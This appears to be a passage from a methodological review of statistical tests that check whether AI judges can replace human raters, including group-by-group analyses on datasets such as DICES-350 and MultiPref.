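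Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o mini's scores reflect the standards of White and liberal raters more closely. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but they don't report the experts' backgrounds. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that Black users would find the model more emotionally aware.

The results are also less certain than their consistency across seven models suggests. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by race could use at most 690 ratings per group. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that another 138 Black raters would have produced the same effect. Training models on two random halves of one group would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

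How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Replacing individual toxicity ratings with a majority vote reduced the improvement from 0.242 to 0.158, a loss more than twice as large as the difference between using women's and men's feedback. Averaging the ratings for each response kept nearly all of the improvement, at 0.229. Unlike a majority vote, an average retains some information about dissent, because one strong objection among three ratings lowers it.

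The experiment doesn't show whether people prefer a model trained on their own group's feedback. They may not, since Lee and colleagues found that people liked the RLAIF and RLHF models about equally, even though their reward models differed in how well they predicted human choices. Researchers could test this by having Black and White raters choose between responses from a model trained on Black raters' feedback and one trained on White raters' feedback, without telling them which is which.

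## Statistical tests run group by group

A developer whose AI judge agrees with people 74% of the time still has to decide whether that is good enough to stop paying human raters. Researchers have developed pass-or-fail tests that compare the judge with an ordinary rater from the same pool. The judge passes if its labels would be about as useful as those of one more person. When run on the whole pool, these tests can hide poor agreement with one group, just as an average agreement rate can, but researchers can also run some of them within each group.

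### Holding out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, hold out one human rater at a time and check, for each item, whether the AI judge's label or the held-out rater's label matches more of the remaining raters. They then compare how often the judge does at least as well as the held-out rater with how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge's rate may be lower by up to 10 percentage points if the raters are crowdworkers, 15 if they are trained annotators and 20 if they are experts, because expert labels cost more. The judge wins against a rater if a significance test shows that it is within this margin, and it passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

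None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested on 120 pairs from MT-Bench passed with a plain prompt. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the pairs. The better-known figure of 85% agreement for GPT-4 excludes ties.

The test favors a judge that follows the majority. For example, suppose eight raters choose response A for an item, two choose B, and the judge chooses A. When the researchers hold out one of the B raters, that rater matches one of the nine others and the judge matches eight, so the judge does better. When they hold out an A rater, the judge and the rater do equally well. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score. The more often a group disagrees with everyone else, the more easily such a judge beats its members. Beating a group's members is therefore not evidence that the judge shares their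 preferences.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where the one person who objects may belong to an underrepresented group. They propose adapting the test to give minority votes more weight.

### Replacing one label in three

The Alternative Annotator Test works only if the same people label many of the same items. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected don't meet its requirements, or those of a similar test. Their AltRA-Test, from November 2026, needs only several human labels per item, and it doesn't matter who gave them. It works as follows:

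1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of each set of three and replace one label with the AI judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, then add a margin equal to 10% of human disagreement, which is one minus the human alpha.
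6. Repeat all of this 300 times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If the human alpha is 0.28, human disagreement is 0.72 and the margin is 0.072, so the mixed panels' alpha can be as low as 0.208. In practice it has to be somewhat higher, because the result must stay above zero in nearly all the repetitions.

The 10% margin applies to a panel in which two of the three labels are still human, so the AI label appears in two of the three pairs of labels. Under Omar and colleagues' formulas, and assuming that the judge uses each label as often as people do, the margin lets the judge disagree with people up to 15% more often than people disagree with each other. For example, if two raters choose the same response 64% of the time, they disagree 36% of the time. The judge can then disagree with them up to 41.4% of the time, an agreement rate of 58.6%.

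Omar and colleagues chose 10% by simulating raters and judges with known error rates. With 200 items, judges that made fewer errors than the human raters passed 98% of the time, and judges that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better judges passed 88% of the time.

The margin grows as people agree less, so a useless judge can pass if the human labels are nearly random. In the simulations, a judge that chose labels at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. The researchers recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

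### Results for whole pools

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every format, which left 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, the judge passed in 71 of them (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, the number rose to 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a judge that can try up to five prompts on the same data has more chances to pass by luck.

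The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed when rating restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was.

The text dataset closest to the labels used in training is MultiPref, where people say which of two responses they prefer and how strongly. The human alpha is 0.28, so the limit is the 0.208 calculated above. These are the mixed panels' alphas when the judges reasoned first:

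| Judge | Alpha with one AI label in three |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 |

The last four are below the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the alpha, so its labels matched human labels better than human labels matched each other. Because the test pooled MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers, it doesn't show whether Gemini's labels were closer to one group's than the other's.

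### A judge that follows the larger group

Omar and colleagues also simulated raters from two groups with different views. The split ranged from nine raters in one group and one in the other to five in each. A judge that labelled like the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when it made more random errors than the human raters. When one group was much larger, a judge that labelled like the smaller one rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters.

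Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, everyone within a group agrees, and the groups prefer different responses on 30% of pairs. Two randomly chosen raters then disagree on 0.30 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 9.6% of pairs. A judge that always matches the larger group disagrees with a random rater on only 0.30 × 0.2 = 6%, so replacing a human label with this judge's label raises agreement, even though the judge never matches the smaller group when the groups differ. A judge that always matches the smaller group disagrees with a random rater on 0.30 × 0.8 = 24% of pairs, far above the limit of about 11%.

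This is the intended behaviour if a developer wants the label that most raters would give. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group for developers who want a judge to represent every group. All the human labels in a panel then come from the same group, so the test compares the judge with a typical member of that group.

### Thirteen groups in DICES-350

The researchers ran the test group by group on the chatbot safety ratings in DICES-350, using its 13 demographic groups and each judge's best prompt. Four of the 11 judges passed the test on the whole pool of raters: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma-3-12B and both GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna). Only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

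All the failures were narrow. The two GPT models' passes on the whole pool were narrow too, clearing the threshold by only about 0.01. Three more judges passed on the whole pool when panels had ten labels instead of three.

Some failures are also likely when a judge has to pass 13 tests. If the results were independent, a judge with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only 51% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because every rater belongs to four of the groups and everyone rated the same conversations. The three judges that failed among Latinx raters were all compared with the same 22 people, so their failures aren't separate pieces of evidence. If those people happened to have unusual views, all three judges could have failed for that reason.

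The test also understates the uncertainty about small groups. It resamples items and labels, but the Latinx group's labels always come from the same 22 people, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with 22 different Latinx raters.

The judge can agree more with a group where it fails than with one where it passes, because the threshold depends on how well each group's members agree with each other. The table shows the lowest alphas that could pass, calculated from the published human alphas and ignoring sampling error. The last column again assumes that the judge uses each label as often as people do.

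| Group | Raters | Human alpha | Lowest passing alpha, mixed panels | Lowest passing alpha between judge and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 123 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Latinx raters agreed with each other more than any other group did, so the threshold for judges was strictest in that group. A judge whose alpha was 0.10 with every group would pass among White raters and fail among Latinx raters. But the strict threshold probably doesn't fully explain the results among Latinx raters, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra passed among Black raters, where the threshold is almost as high.

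Gemma-3-12B's passes in all 13 groups are weaker evidence of good agreement than they seem. Among White raters, a judge could pass on average while agreeing with them barely more than chance. Eight of the 13 groups have a human alpha below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend.

The result is a reason to test the three judges again with more Latinx raters, but it doesn't establish that the judges misjudge what Latinx people consider safe. Movva and colleagues' earlier shuffling test on the same dataset found no group whose ratings GPT-4 matched unusually badly.

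### When AI labels agree too well

A judge that always gives the most popular label can make a panel more consistent than a panel of people, which removes dissent along with noise. Omar and colleagues therefore define a second version of their test, which a judge passes only if it neither lowers nor raises alpha by more than the margin. Researchers can run this version without knowing anyone's group.

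This test is much harder to pass. With the margin still at 10%, the pass rate for simulated judges that made fewer errors than people fell from 98% to 3%. The test is meant to fail these judges, because they do differ from people. But judges exactly as noisy as people also often failed. With a margin of 12.5%, they passed in 36% of simulations with 200 items and 52% with 300.

The researchers tested this version only in simulations, but they ran an older equivalence test, the Statistical Turing Test, on DICES-350. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed. Gemma-3-12B, the only judge that had passed in every group, narrowly failed because it raised agreement too much (p = 0.08). A judge can therefore acceptably replace a typical member of each group and still make the labels more uniform than they would be if people had given them all.

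Passing an equivalence test doesn't show that a judge represents a minority, either. In the earlier example with groups of 80% and 20%, the judge that followed the larger group disagreed with people on 6% of pairs, while people disagreed with each other on 9.6%. If a developer flipped about 4% of the judge's labels at random, the judge would also disagree with people on 9.6% of pairs. The mixed panels would then look as varied as the human ones, but the variation would be noise instead of the smaller group's preferences.

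### Items with more than one acceptable label

All these tests treat each human label as the rater's view, but a rater may find two labels equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise because a comment lacks context or because the instructions don't define a word such as "toxic" precisely. If raters must choose one label, the result depends partly on how they break the tie.

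An AI judge's measured agreement could differ between groups that hold the same views if undecided raters in those groups tend to choose different labels. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40% of raters consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it not toxic, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If the undecided raters choose "toxic" 80% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second, then 64% of the first group's labels are "toxic", compared with 46% of the second's. The groups' majority labels differ, and a judge that answers "toxic" has measured agreement 18 percentage points higher with the first group.

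Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to mark every label they consider reasonable, and call the marked labels a response set. They prove that response sets can't be worked out from single choices, however many raters there are, unless the options and instructions cover every case. For a yes-or-no question, it would be enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. In preference labelling, a tie option could serve the same purpose if raters are told when to use it.

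The study covered 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with single labels performed up to 30% worse than those chosen with response sets. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with single labels. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's judgments were 30% less consistent with human decisions.

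The researchers argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to handle these items. For example, a moderator might want to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic, even if most raters would choose "not toxic" when they can give only one answer.

### Correcting for who was in the sample

Even a well-designed test describes only the people who took part. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, try to estimate what a different population would say, such as older people when most of the raters are young. They use an AI judge's answers to persona prompts, called persona ratings. The estimate has two parts:

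estimate = average prediction for the target population + weighted average error on the human ratings

First, they train a model to predict a person's rating from the text, the person's characteristics and the persona rating. They apply it to people and texts like those in the target population, then check its predictions against the real human ratings and add the average error. The weights make the raters resemble the target population and account for people who were more likely to drop out.

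For example, suppose half the target population is over 55, but only 20% of the raters are. The model predicts that 80% of younger people and 70% of older people will call a set of responses safe, an average of 75%. The actual figures among the raters are 78% and 60%, so the errors are −2 and −10 points. Each older rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−10) = −6 points, which lowers the estimate to 69%. The unweighted average of the human ratings is 74.4%.

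The method is called doubly robust because good weights can make up for poor predictions, and good predictions for poor weights. The predictions in the example were wrong, but correct weights fixed the estimate. If the predictions had been right on average for both age groups, the errors would have averaged zero and poor weights would have done little harm.

This is a safer use of persona prompts than taking their answers as labels. If a persona exaggerates how often a group takes offence, the prediction model can learn from the human ratings to adjust for that, and if the persona ratings are useless, the model can give them little weight.

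Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on an artificial dataset and on two based on PRISM and DICES. They checked how often its 95% confidence intervals contained the true average:

| Method | PRISM-based data | DICES-based data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the persona ratings | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, which combines both but assumes a representative sample | 66% | 40% |
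| Doubly robust estimate | 93% | 86% |

The new method is clearly the best of these, although its 86% is still below 95%. The PRISM test is less realistic than its name suggests because GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings, while the DICES test used ratings from real people. In both tests, the researchers made most of the persona ratings by adding errors to the ratings they were meant to predict. When AI models generated the persona ratings for DICES instead, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, and models with higher correlations gave more reliable intervals.

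The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics give the same ratings, on average, whether or not they were in the sample. Researchers can't check this with the sample alone. Like HUMAINE's census weights, the method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. It also can't correct for a sample with no older people, because there are no ratings from them to weight more heavily.

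The result is an average rating for a population, not a label for each response. But researchers could replace each rating with a 1 when the AI label matches the person's label and a 0 when it doesn't. The same formula would then estimate how often the judge agrees with the target population.

### What data the methods need

| Method | Human labels | Information about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | At least three raters who share 50 to 100 items | An ID for each rater |
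| AltRA-Test, whole pool | At least three labels per item, on about 100 items | None |
| AltRA-Test, by group | At least three labels per item from each group, on about 100 items | The group behind each label |
| AltRA-Test, equivalence version | At least three labels per item, on several hundred items | None |
| Response sets | New ratings in which people mark every acceptable label | The group behind each rating, to compare groups |
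| Doubly robust estimation | Ratings from the available raters, plus unrated texts like those the target population would see | Characteristics of the raters and the target population, and who dropped out |

The requirement of three labels per item from each group is hard to meet with response preference data. PRISM and HUMAINE have only one rater per item. MultiPref has two experts and two crowdworkers per pair, which leaves each group one label short.

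Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts, with at least ten raters each, are more promising. If raters were assigned to prompts at random, a group that makes up a fifth of the raters would have three or more labels on about a third of the prompts, or roughly 830. That is well above the 100 items the test requires, although researchers would first have to check that each group's alpha reaches 0.2.
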